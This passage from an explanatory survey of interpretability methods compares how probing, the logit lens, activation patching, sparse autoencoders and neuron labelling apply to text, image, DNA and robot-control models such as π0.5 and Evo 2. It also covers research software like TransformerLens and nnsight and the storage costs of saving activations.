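π0.5 is quite different. Its input combines camera images, an instruction and readings of the robot's own body, such as joint angles. Google's vision-language model PaliGemma processes these, and a smaller second network, the action expert, works out the movements. The expert has 18 layers and, in the version most researchers study, 50 positions, one for each upcoming step of movement. At every layer its attention can draw on PaliGemma's activations. PaliGemma runs once per output, but the expert usually runs ten times, once for each refinement of the movements. One run of movements therefore produces 18 × 50 × 10 = 9,000 activations in the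 expert alone. The vectors also differ in size: 2,048 numbers per position in PaliGemma and 1,024 in the expert.

Each network still updates a vector layer by layer, as a text model does. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which uses probes to monitor robot models while they run, describes each layer's output in π0.5 as the previous vector plus whatever the layer adds. The hard part for the researcher is deciding which network to read and at which pass.

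*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the broadest comparison so far. It covers five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, and ACT, an 80-million-parameter robot policy that takes no language input. The VLAs connect their language and movement sides in different ways. SmolVLA, the smallest, alternates between layers where the expert draws on the language side and layers where it draws only on its own action positions. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers, has no separate expert.

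In robot-control models that pair a vision-language network with an action expert, the two networks seem to encode different information. In SmolVLA, probes for the physical state of the scene scored 0.58 on the expert's activations and 0.13 on the vision-language network's. In π0.5, a classifier identified the robot's goal with 76.4% accuracy from PaliGemma, the vision-language network, and 62.6% from the expert. Reading only the vision-language network may therefore miss where the robot's hand is, while reading only the expert may give a weaker picture of the robot's goal. However, the physical-state and goal results come from different models, and the gap in π0.5 is modest.

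The same layer number can also matter much more in one model than in another. Grant and colleagues found that zeroing any single layer of the model X-VLA made it fail every task. Zeroing one expert layer of SmolVLA lowered its average success on a group of object-handling tasks only from 87.6% to 76.5%, but cut its success on longer tasks by more than half.

Activation patching also requires positions in one run to match positions in the other. When two tasks have instructions of different lengths, every position after the instructions shifts. In those cases, Grant and colleagues replaced activations only at the 50 action positions, not at the image or text positions. Averaging those 50 positions into one vector would be simpler, but in π0.5 it destroys information the robot needs in order to act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also focuses on the action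 side, using patching to trace how instructions affect the action expert of π0.5 and the action decoder of GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia.

A model that resembles a text model isn't necessarily easier to read. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that simple linear probes recovered action-related properties accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA, whose design is much closer to Llama's. A researcher who probed only OpenVLA might have wrongly concluded that robot models don't represent their actions in a readable form.

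### What language-model tools take for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (ICML 2026) gives a general account of these mismatches. It argues that the standard tools rely on properties that text transformers happen to have, such as a single residual stream, a single output matrix, layers of one design, one pass per output, and a target token that a researcher can check. The guide turns seven such properties into cautions, labelled A1 to A7, sorts VLAs into seven architecture types, and identifies which properties each type lacks, which range from two to six in number. It thus shows where a language-model tool is safe to use, where it needs a small adaptation, and where it won't work without re-engineering.

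The guide covers only VLAs, but its five examples are a useful check on the other kinds of model as well:

| Convenience | Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP (picture network) | Evo 2 | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the image encoders | No, two of different widths |
| Layers of one design | Yes | Yes | No, convolution and attention | Yes, in the Llama 2 core | Only within each network |
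| One pass per output | Yes, per word piece | Yes | Yes, per letter | Seven per movement | About ten in the expert |
| One matrix that scores output tokens | Yes | No, the output is a vector | Yes, for DNA letters | Yes | Not for movements |
| A target token to check | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, since several movements may succeed | No |

Evo 2 keeps four of the five and π0.5 keeps almost none, so "not a language model" is too broad a category to predict which tools will work. The table leaves out some problems described above, such as CLIP's discarded patches and the windows of DNA that Evo 2 needs.

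The guide's most worrying claim is that tools keep returning plausible numbers when their assumptions fail. Suppose a researcher wants to predict from π0.5's activations whether the gripper is about to close. If they train a probe on PaliGemma and apply it to the expert, the program stops with an error, because the probe has 2,048 weights and the expert's activations have only 1,024 numbers per position. That mistake wastes a few minutes. If they instead attach a hook to layer 9 of the expert and save its output under the layer's name, the hook runs on all ten passes and each pass overwrites the one before, so the file holds only the tenth. The file still has the expected shape, 50 positions by 1,024 numbers, and a probe trained on it might reach 90% accuracy.

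By the tenth pass, however, the movements are nearly finished, so the probe may be reading little more than the command the network is about to output. The software raises no error, so the researcher may report that the model settles early in its computation on closing the gripper, and other people may build on that claim. The same code gives the right answer on a text model, where each prompt takes one pass, so testing it there first would only make the researcher more confident. A researcher who thought to count how many times the hook runs would find the mistake.

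### How research software attaches to a model

Research software reads a model's activations mainly by rewriting the model in a standard form or by intercepting values as the original code runs. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, was the best-known example of rewriting. Its older versions mapped every supported model onto one shared transformer implementation, so an analysis written for GPT-2 would also run on Llama.

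Rewriting took more work as the number of models grew. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture needed its own substantial implementation, and that any difference from the original could introduce bugs. By version 2.0 the library supported roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others kept coming in. The rewritten models could also give slightly different results from the originals. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives the example of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word piece to a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used, and the error then grows. With Mixtral in half precision, the errors in the output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is small but larger than usual.

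Version 3.0, released in April 2026, no longer rewrites models. It keeps the model code from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and adds an adapter for each architecture. The adapter matches the original parts to a short list of standard ones (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and blocks) and gives the places to read standard names. For example, the input to the first block is "blocks.0.hook_in" in every supported model. Larson, now the main maintainer, reports that the release supported 48 architectures, including LLaVA, and about 9,000 models. Automated tests compare each adapter's outputs with those of the original model.

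The change also introduced a silent error. The old version adjusted a model's weights while loading it, without changing its predictions, whereas the new one keeps the raw weights by default. TransformerLens' migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. In GPT-2, normalisation subtracts a vector's average before each layer reads it, so the old library could shift every vector to an average of zero without affecting the output. The vector (3, 5, 1, 7), whose average is 4, would become (−1, 1, −3, 3) in the old version. A probe that answers "yes" when the first two numbers add up to more than 4 would answer "no" for the old vector, where the sum is 0, and "yes" for the new one, where it is 8. The model's prediction is the same either way, so checking the output won't reveal the problem. Calling "enable_compatibility_mode" restores the old processing.

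nnsight used the original code from the beginning. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe it as an extension of PyTorch, paired with a service that runs experiments on models too large for a researcher's own machine. Users write ordinary Python that reads or changes any internal value, and nnsight carries out the instructions during the real computation. It works with any PyTorch model and includes ready-made wrappers for Hugging Face models, for the image generators in the diffusers library, and for vLLM, a system that runs language models at high speed.

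TransformerLens and nnsight now take the same approach to rewriting models, and differ mainly in how much they standardise. Users of plain nnsight have to know what each model's code calls its parts. For example, Hugging Face's code calls the tenth block "transformer.h[9]" in GPT-2 and "model.layers[9]" in Llama. TransformerLens uses the same names across models, but only where a model fits its list of standard parts. It has adapters for Mamba, a family of text models without attention, but they are labelled experimental. Its general verification suite skips these adapters because the suite contains "transformer-shaped assumptions", so they have separate tests.

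An adapter for Evo 2 would raise the same questions, since most of its layers have no attention components to name. For π0.5, a standard name like "blocks.0.hook_in" doesn't specify which network or pass the user means. nnsight can attach to the PyTorch versions of all four kinds of model, so it is closer to model-agnostic in the sense of attaching to any architecture, but it leaves the choice of where to read entirely to the user. There is still demand for a common interface. In August 2026 Neuronpedia, the site for browsing features, announced its own engine, interp-engine, as "Fast, Standardized, and Easy-to-Use".

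### What it costs to store the activations

Access also depends on storage, which varies enormously between the four kinds of model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 has 4,096 numbers at each position. At two bytes per number, one million DNA letters at one layer take

1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8.2 gigabytes.

The same letters stored as plain text take one megabyte, so the activations are about 8,000 times larger. Saving all 32 layers takes 262 gigabytes. The 40-billion-parameter version has 8,192 numbers per position, so one layer takes twice as much space, 16.4 gigabytes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so saving one layer of the smaller model for a whole genome would take about 25 terabytes before compression.

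Activations from image and robot models take much less storage per example. One CLIP layer produces about half a megabyte per picture, and one layer of π0.5's action expert produces about one megabyte per run of movements, even with all ten passes saved. The 8.2 gigabytes needed for a million DNA letters would hold about 8,000 of these runs. A robotics team can often save everything and decide later what to read. Someone working on whole genomes usually has to choose a layer beforehand, or process the activations as they are computed and then discard them.

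Text models reach the same scale once they are large enough. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's trillion-parameter language model, to train a sparse autoencoder. Tens of millions of word pieces are enough for smaller models, but Goodfire judged that a model this large needed billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. Its engineers saved one layer's activations for 3 billion word pieces, which took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 gigabytes per million positions.

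Speed was a bigger obstacle than disk space. At 100 word pieces a second, the job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models quickly, and reached 14,000 a second on a machine with eight graphics processors. Ten such machines could finish the job in about six hours. To reach that speed, the engineers only had the model process existing text, because it can handle many positions at once when reading but generates new text one piece at a time. They also copied activations out through a separate process so that writing to disk never held up the model. These are the company's own figures.

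Part of the work was matching each vector to its token. SGLang joins unrelated documents into one list to keep the processors busy, so a 300-token news article and a 200-token recipe can arrive as a single block of 500 vectors. A program that treats the block as one document will label the recipe's vectors as positions 301 to 500 of the article, even though the vectors themselves are correct. SGLang also cuts long documents into chunks, so a position within a chunk isn't the position within the document. Goodfire wrote code to separate the documents and attach the right source and position to each vector.

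The hardware influenced which vector the engineers saved. The model was split across eight processors, each holding part of every layer, so at many points in the computation no single processor had a complete vector. The engineers recorded the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution, where the parts had already been combined. This was also a sensible place to train a sparse autoencoder.

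Goodfire's code stores a sequence number and a position for every vector, which is enough to identify a token at a known layer. For DNA, the code would also need to record the strand and the start of the window. For π0.5, it would need to add which of the two networks produced the vector, the pass number, and when in the rollout the robot took its pictures.

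## Turning internal states into outputs people can read

An activation from Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers that no one can interpret just by looking at them. The logit lens makes the activation readable by applying the model's last step, which turns numbers into words. Evo 2, CLIP and π0.5 have different last steps, so the lens reveals much less on those models, or nothing.

### The logit lens step by step

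The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. Llama normally makes a prediction by normalising the last layer's activation, multiplying it by the output matrix W, and turning the resulting scores into probabilities. The lens applies the same steps to the activation h from any earlier layer:

Scores: s = W · norm(h)

Probabilities: pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

W has one row for each of the n word pieces, so each word piece gets a score. The researcher then reads off the few with the highest probabilities.

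For example, suppose a model's activation at each position has two numbers, and its vocabulary has three word pieces, with rows (3, 1) for "Paris", (1, 2) for "city" and (0, 1) for "the". After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a middle layer's activation is (1, 7). Dividing by its root mean square, 5, normalises it to (0.2, 1.4). The scores are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.4, so the lens gives "Paris" 23%, "city" 64% and "the" 13%. Later layers add (13, −5), which makes the final activation (14, 2), or (1.4, 0.2) after normalisation. The scores become 4.4, 1.8 and 0.2, which raises "Paris" to 92%.

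Skipping the normalisation at the middle layer would give scores of 10, 15 and 7, and the lens would give "city" a probability of 99%, which is far too high. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids this error by normalising any vector that hasn't already been normalised. It uses the lens to find where language models suppress the correct answer when counting characters.

The final score is a sum, so a researcher can also divide it among the layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. In the example, the final normalisation divides everything by 10. The middle activation then contributes 1.0 to the score for "Paris" and the later layers contribute 3.4, for a total of 4.4.

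The lens is informative for text because the layers share one stream, the output matrix reads from that stream, and each row of that matrix corresponds to a token people can read. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 typically forms the correct next word around its middle layers, and the later layers raise that word's probability. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to multilingual models in 2024 and found that the middle layers process meaning in a form closest to English, even when the model answers in another language.

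But training adjusted the output matrix to suit only the last layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers because readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues reduced this problem with the "tuned lens", which learns a small correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may also overwrite the top word at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word.

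### Four letters instead of 128,000 word pieces

Evo 2 has one residual stream and one output matrix, so the lens runs on it without changes and returns probabilities for four letters. A letter carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits and a word piece log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17, so it would take nine letters to match one word piece. Most readings carry less than the maximum. If a middle layer gives A 70% and the other letters 10% each, the remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 10, or about 1.36 bits, so the reading provides only about 0.64 bits.

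The letters are also uninformative as labels. Almost all human introns, the stretches that cells cut out of an RNA message, begin with GT, so if an activation encodes the end of an exon, the lens should show a high probability for G. It would show the same thing if the activation encoded a repeated sequence whose next letter is G. A biologist who reads "G, 95%" can't tell which of the two the activation encodes.

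So much stays hidden because of the output matrix. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and four scores have three independent differences. The lens on the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 therefore responds to only three of 4,096 independent directions, apart from the overall scale, which normalisation sets. A feature for "exon" could lie almost entirely in the other 4,093. Llama's output matrix, by contrast, has far more rows than the activation has numbers, so nearly any change to an activation changes some word's score.

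A larger vocabulary doesn't by itself give a DNA model's tokens readable meanings. Each six-letter token in Nucleotide Transformer is one of 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations and carries up to 12 bits, but "GATTAC" doesn't name a biological function any more than "G" does. To name a direction in a DNA model, researchers have to use existing annotations or study the sequences that activate that direction most.

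### Pictures: borrowing words from another network

Image classifiers have named outputs. InceptionV1 chooses among 1,000 categories, a choice that carries at most about 10 bits. But its output matrix takes the 1,024 numbers that the last layer produces, so it can't be applied directly to a middle layer with 512 numbers per position.

CLIP's image encoder has no output vocabulary, but researchers can use the space it shares with CLIP's text encoder as a partial substitute. The image encoder's last step projects its summary vector into this space. Researchers write a list of captions, convert each to a vector with the text encoder, project a middle-layer activation from the image encoder into the same space, and rank the captions by their similarity to it.

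The method is limited by the list of descriptions people choose. If the list contains "elephant" and "rhinoceros" but not "wrinkled grey hide", the method can't return the texture, even if that is what the activation encodes. TextSpan, which labels CLIP's attention heads, also picks from a fixed set of descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review, reports that Balasubramanian and colleagues extended TextSpan to other vision transformers by mapping those models' internal parts into CLIP's space. The words then come from CLIP rather than from the model under study.

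Chat models that accept pictures are easier, because image patches pass through a language model that already has an output matrix. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the lens at each patch's position to get a probability for every word. The review describes work on LLaVA 1.5 in which late-layer activations at a patch's position matched words for the object there. It also describes a study that reduced hallucinations by using the lens to locate objects and then editing the activations.

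Some image activations need adjusting before the lens is applied. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) multiplies them by a matrix built from attention heads that read printed text in pictures. This method takes one run of the model, whereas the direct approach needs a separate run for each image position.

An activation can also be turned into a picture. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) studies models that can both write and draw. Its method, V-Lens, aims to reveal concepts that the model uses but doesn't mention. It takes a middle-layer activation from a word in the model's answer, centres and rescales it, and inserts it into a request for a drawing. Because an image generator will add details that don't come from the activation, the paper also makes a reference drawing from the word alone, such as "animal".

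### Movements: bins or continuous numbers

OpenVLA reuses 256 of Llama 2's rarest word pieces as movement bins, so the logit lens can return either words or bins. Each of the seven numbers in a movement is a choice among 256 bins, or 8 bits, so a movement carries up to 56 bits. The meaning of a bin depends on its place in the sequence. The same bin can mean a shift of the hand in the first slot and a gripper setting in the seventh.

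π0.5's action expert outputs continuous numbers and has no words to rank. Another design, *VOTE* (2025), runs its language model once, takes the final activation at a single special position, and passes it through a small network that outputs several movements directly.

For models like these, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, built an "action lens". They took the part of the policy that turns the last activation into movement numbers and applied it to middle layers, at every refinement pass. They then measured how much the tentative movement changed when they altered the instruction but not the scene:

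D = (1/d) × ‖a(altered instruction) − a(original instruction)‖²

Here a is the list of predicted numbers and d is its length. Across four robot models, random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, then the name of an object not in the scene. The gaps generally grew in later passes.

The action lens therefore shows that the instruction affects the computation, but not that the movement shifts towards the requested object, because D measures only the size of the change. The result is still a list of numbers, which an engineer can plot as a path but can't read as a concept.

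### Choosing one number to explain

Activation patching and attribution methods don't need a vocabulary, but they require a single number whose change they can measure. Researchers must choose that number, and if they choose poorly, a correct calculation can measure the wrong thing.

For text, researchers usually use the difference between the scores a model gives two words. *For What Reason?* (2026), on how language models encode cause and contrast, uses the score for "able" minus the score for "unable". Taking the difference cancels out anything that raises both scores equally. For image classifiers, researchers use a class score, such as the score for "cat", or the difference between the scores for "cat" and "dog". With CLIP, they can use the similarity between a picture and a caption.

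For DNA, researchers usually compare the likelihood of a normal sequence with that of a mutated one. A model that predicts the next letter gives each sequence a log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of its letters, and the target is

Δ = log-likelihood(mutated) − log-likelihood(normal).

A more negative Δ means the model scores the mutation as more disruptive. If the model gives the normal letter a probability of 0.6 and the mutated letter 0.05, that position contributes ln(0.05/0.6) ≈ −2.48. The mutation also affects later predictions. If the probability of one later letter falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the rest don't change, that adds ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22, for a total of −2.71.

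Patching between the runs can explain only the smaller part of this total, the −0.22 from the effect on later letters. The −2.48 comes from the model's prediction at the mutated position, which depends only on the letters before it. Those letters are the same in both sequences, so the activations behind the prediction are identical and swapping them changes nothing. To explain the −2.48, a researcher can use the difference between the scores for the two letters, just as with two words.

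Nucleotide Transformer uses context from both sides of each position, so calculating its version of the score requires hiding each position in turn, with one model run per position. To reduce computation, *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) instead used probabilities from sequences with no positions hidden.

The likelihood is also only a proxy for what biologists care about. *Beyond the Black Box* used Evo 2 to score mutations in ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood-vessel disorder, with 8,192-letter windows. Δ separated harmful from harmless mutations with an AUROC of 0.797, but only 13 of the 309 mutations were in the harmless group. On 39 mutations that several tools could score, Evo 2 reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026), which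 computes likelihoods for Evo 2 and other DNA models, concludes that such models fail to learn how the position of regulatory signals matters. The likelihood might instead depend on something simpler, such as the share of A and T in a sequence, and explaining Δ would then mean little more than explaining letter counts.

For robots, a common choice is one dimension of movement, such as how far the hand moves up. Other researchers score the whole movement. Grant and colleagues compare movements by the cosine of the angle between them, so two movements in the same direction match perfectly even if one is twice as large. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi use the model's training loss, the squared gap between the predicted movement and a human demonstration. They note that this shows whether language influences the action, but not whether the model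 interprets the language correctly.

Their study also tested a shortcut. Exact patching would take 900 runs to cover every layer and position of π0.5's expert, even for a single refinement pass. Attribution patching estimates all 900 effects from two runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the target

The faster approximation to exact patching assumes that the target changes linearly with the activation. Its estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. When direction words such as "left" and "right" were reversed, the approximation gave near-zero or slightly positive effects at four layers of π0.5 where exact patching found strongly negative ones. The approximation runs on both models, so its failure on π0.5 can be seen only by comparing it with exact patching.

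### Word labels inside robot models

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the idea behind the logit lens to a robot model's weights. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP (also called the feed-forward layer) adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation:

MLP output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

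The strengths f depend on the input, but the vectors w are fixed. Following earlier work on language models by Geva and colleagues, the Berkeley team multiplied each w by the output matrix and read the highest-scoring word pieces. This method needs no robot data, and the team chose it over sparse autoencoders because open robot datasets are small.

Researchers compared π0 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it started from. They took ten random vectors from each of the 18 layers in both models and counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The proportion of meaningful vectors was similar in the two models, although π0 had been trained to output only movements. One vector in layer 15 had "tough", "strength" and "strongest" among its top tokens. Movement tokens appeared at every layer and were most common at the last, but the researchers estimated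 that training had changed fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions.

The team then tested whether the labels matched the neurons' effects on the robot's behaviour. They selected groups of neurons labelled with related words and fixed their activations at a constant value. They ran OpenVLA on ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator, with ten rollouts per task, using groups of 10 or 20 neurons and strengths from 2 to 20. Fixing "fast" groups moved the robot's hand 27.73% further on average than fixing "slow" groups, and 148.54% further in the best setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardised differences ranged from negligible (0.09) to large (1.4). Because this test compares "fast" with "slow", it doesn't show how much either differs from the unmodified model.

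In a second simulation, activating "up" neurons throughout the model moved the hand by an average of 0.098 in the simulator's units. Activating only those in the second half of the layers moved it by 0.086, and activating only those in the first half moved it by 0.007. Almost all the effect therefore came from late layers, close to the movement output.

For the physical test, the team used a UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movement tokens. They first fine-tuned the model on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket at three heights and 120 recordings of it putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds, all of which they made themselves. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each concept, they chose six neurons by keyword, such as "low", or "slow" and "safe", and set their strength to 10.

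Over ten rollouts per condition, changing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and changing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Changing the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results close to the normal model's. Changing six random neurons had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction worked less well than changing the neurons. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the normal model's movements while the team measured what the altered model would have done at each step, so the test shows that the predictions changed but not that a robot completed the task more slowly.

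### What the labels describe

Some of the labels are probably left over from language training. Another π0 vector, in the last layer, gives the names "javier", "jorge" and "alberto", which are hard to connect to moving a robot arm. PaliGemma learned such words from text, and π0's training never required them again, so nothing forced the vectors to change. Finding equally readable vectors in both models therefore suggests that the words survived π0's training, but not that π0 uses them.

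The steering results are better evidence, because random neurons didn't have the same effect. A few vectors also link words and movements directly. One "up" vector in OpenVLA has a movement bin among its top five entries, and one "slow" vector in π0-FAST has several movement tokens listed beside "slowly". But setting neurons to a high constant only shows what they can do, which may differ from what they do in an ordinary rollout. Two of the four concepts had no clear effect on the arm, and the random comparison used one fixed set of neurons. The team also warns that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

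Later work shows that a robot-control model's activations can encode an instruction that the robot doesn't follow. Jiang and colleagues asked π0.5 to pick up a different object in a familiar simulated scene. Simple probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activations at the instruction's words, yet the robot went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. Before fine-tuning, these activations grouped mainly by object, but afterwards those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. Grant and colleagues found that probes could tell types of prompt apart with over 99% accuracy, although π0.5 still completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials when told not to.

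A word label on a robot neuron is best treated as a guess about the neuron's role. Häon and colleagues found some support for the labels "slow" and "low" in π0-FAST. A stronger test would check whether the "slow" neurons become active when the unmodified robot moves slowly, and whether switching them off makes it speed up.

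## The unit of analysis: neurons, sparse features and curved shapes

Labeling a robot-control model's neuron with a word helps only if a single neuron is a sensible thing to label. Interpretability researchers now work with three kinds of unit: the network's own neurons, the sparse features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations, and curved shapes in activation space, on which nearby points stand for similar things. The choice of unit matters to the case for using one toolkit on all models, because if activations have similar structure whatever the data, a unit that works on text should also work on images, DNA and robot movements.

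### Sparse features and superposition

The main reason for using SAE features is superposition. Anthropic (2022) describes an imaginary image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons behave like this, but they seemed to be rare in large language models. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were usually all present, a network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was rare, it stored all five in superposition, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

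Neighbouring corners are 72° apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The network can clean this up with

output = ReLU(1.45 × reading − 0.45),

which gives 1 for the concept that is present and 0 for the other four. Trouble starts when two concepts occur together. If they are 144° apart, each one reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and comes out as 0, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62 and comes out as 0.45. If each concept independently appears in 5% of inputs, about 10% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure is 84%. Superposition therefore pays off when concepts are rare, and how rare they are depends on the data.

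An SAE is supposed to recover the overlapping directions, but its training objective can distort them. Suppose a text model represents "dog" as an "animal" direction plus a "dog" direction, at right angles and each at strength 1. Using two features adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum, at strength √2, adds only 1.41λ, so training pushes the SAE toward the single feature. The "animal" feature then stays at zero on dogs, and a search for animals that relies on it will miss every dog. This is called absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish it from splitting, where one concept spreads over several features. In both cases, the information can be present even when a feature is inactive.

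Researchers can measure such errors properly only when they know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known features, a varying number of which were active at once. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Another design, which makes assumptions about how often each feature occurs, recovered 100% when those assumptions covered the real frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. Nobody knows the true features of Llama, let alone Evo 2 or π0.5, so a poor setting on a real model is much harder to notice.

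The right settings also seem to differ between modalities. Joseph and colleagues, who built the vision toolkit Prisma, reported in 2025 that good SAEs for vision transformers can be much less sparse than good SAEs for language models, with more features active at each position. This may be because one image patch can contain an edge, a texture, a colour and part of an object. Someone who copies k from a text model's SAE to one for CLIP could make the same kind of mistake as in the synthetic experiment, without any warning. They also found cases where replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the model's loss, which is odd because a reconstruction discards information, although some of what it discards may be noise.

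Two SAEs trained with the same settings on the same data can learn different features. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared across different runs. Top-k SAEs varied more between runs than those with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

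Whether a feature returns when the SAE is retrained matters most where people can't read the data. With a text model, a researcher can look at the passages that activate a feature and judge whether they belong together. With Evo 2, a feature that matches no annotation might be undescribed biology, and retraining the SAE to see whether the feature returns is one of the few easy checks. A feature that doesn't return is a poor candidate for a laboratory experiment. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a feature can return without being meaningful, since two runs can share the same error.

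Features can also match annotations by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis hadn't corrected for the huge number of comparisons. The same mistake is easy to make with an SAE. Checking 30,000 features against 100 annotations takes 3 million comparisons, so a threshold with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 3,000 matches by chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative, such as a network with random weights.

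Of the three units, SAE features have still been studied in the widest range of models. Researchers have trained SAEs on text models, CLIP, the speech model Whisper, protein models and Evo 2, and Grant and colleagues used them on robot policies. This shows that the method runs on all of these modalities. It is much weaker evidence that the models' activations are alike, because the features depend heavily on the SAE's settings and random initialization.

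### Cammarata's case for neurons

Researchers who use an SAE have to train and tune a second network, then trust its results. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most of this effort is unnecessary because a network's own neurons are already readable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata starts with the examples that had convinced him and others of superposition. He now says that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that he had seen the images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might share. Finding a common description afterwards is a weak test, because people can find something in common among almost any set of pictures. The V shape does somewhat better because it also fits other images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks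 Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames activate the neuron and rounded shapes push it the other way. But *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. Whether the neuron has one function or two depends on how you describe what it detects.

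Cammarata and Chris Olah found another example in 2019. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its output across neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. If he's right, the best-known natural example of superposition doesn't actually show it. The tiny networks of 2022 still show that superposition can happen, but their designers forced them to represent five concepts with two numbers.

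The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata added newer architectural improvements, kept the size and training data the same, and now considers 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. These percentages depend on what he counts as easily interpretable. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of network sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one car neuron that covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition would predict that a network with limited capacity mixes unrelated concepts, but he reports that this didn't happen.

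His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses also contained "pr" words.

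Besides the roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that he thinks have one main job, he estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models, including Qwen's, use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the running vector x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

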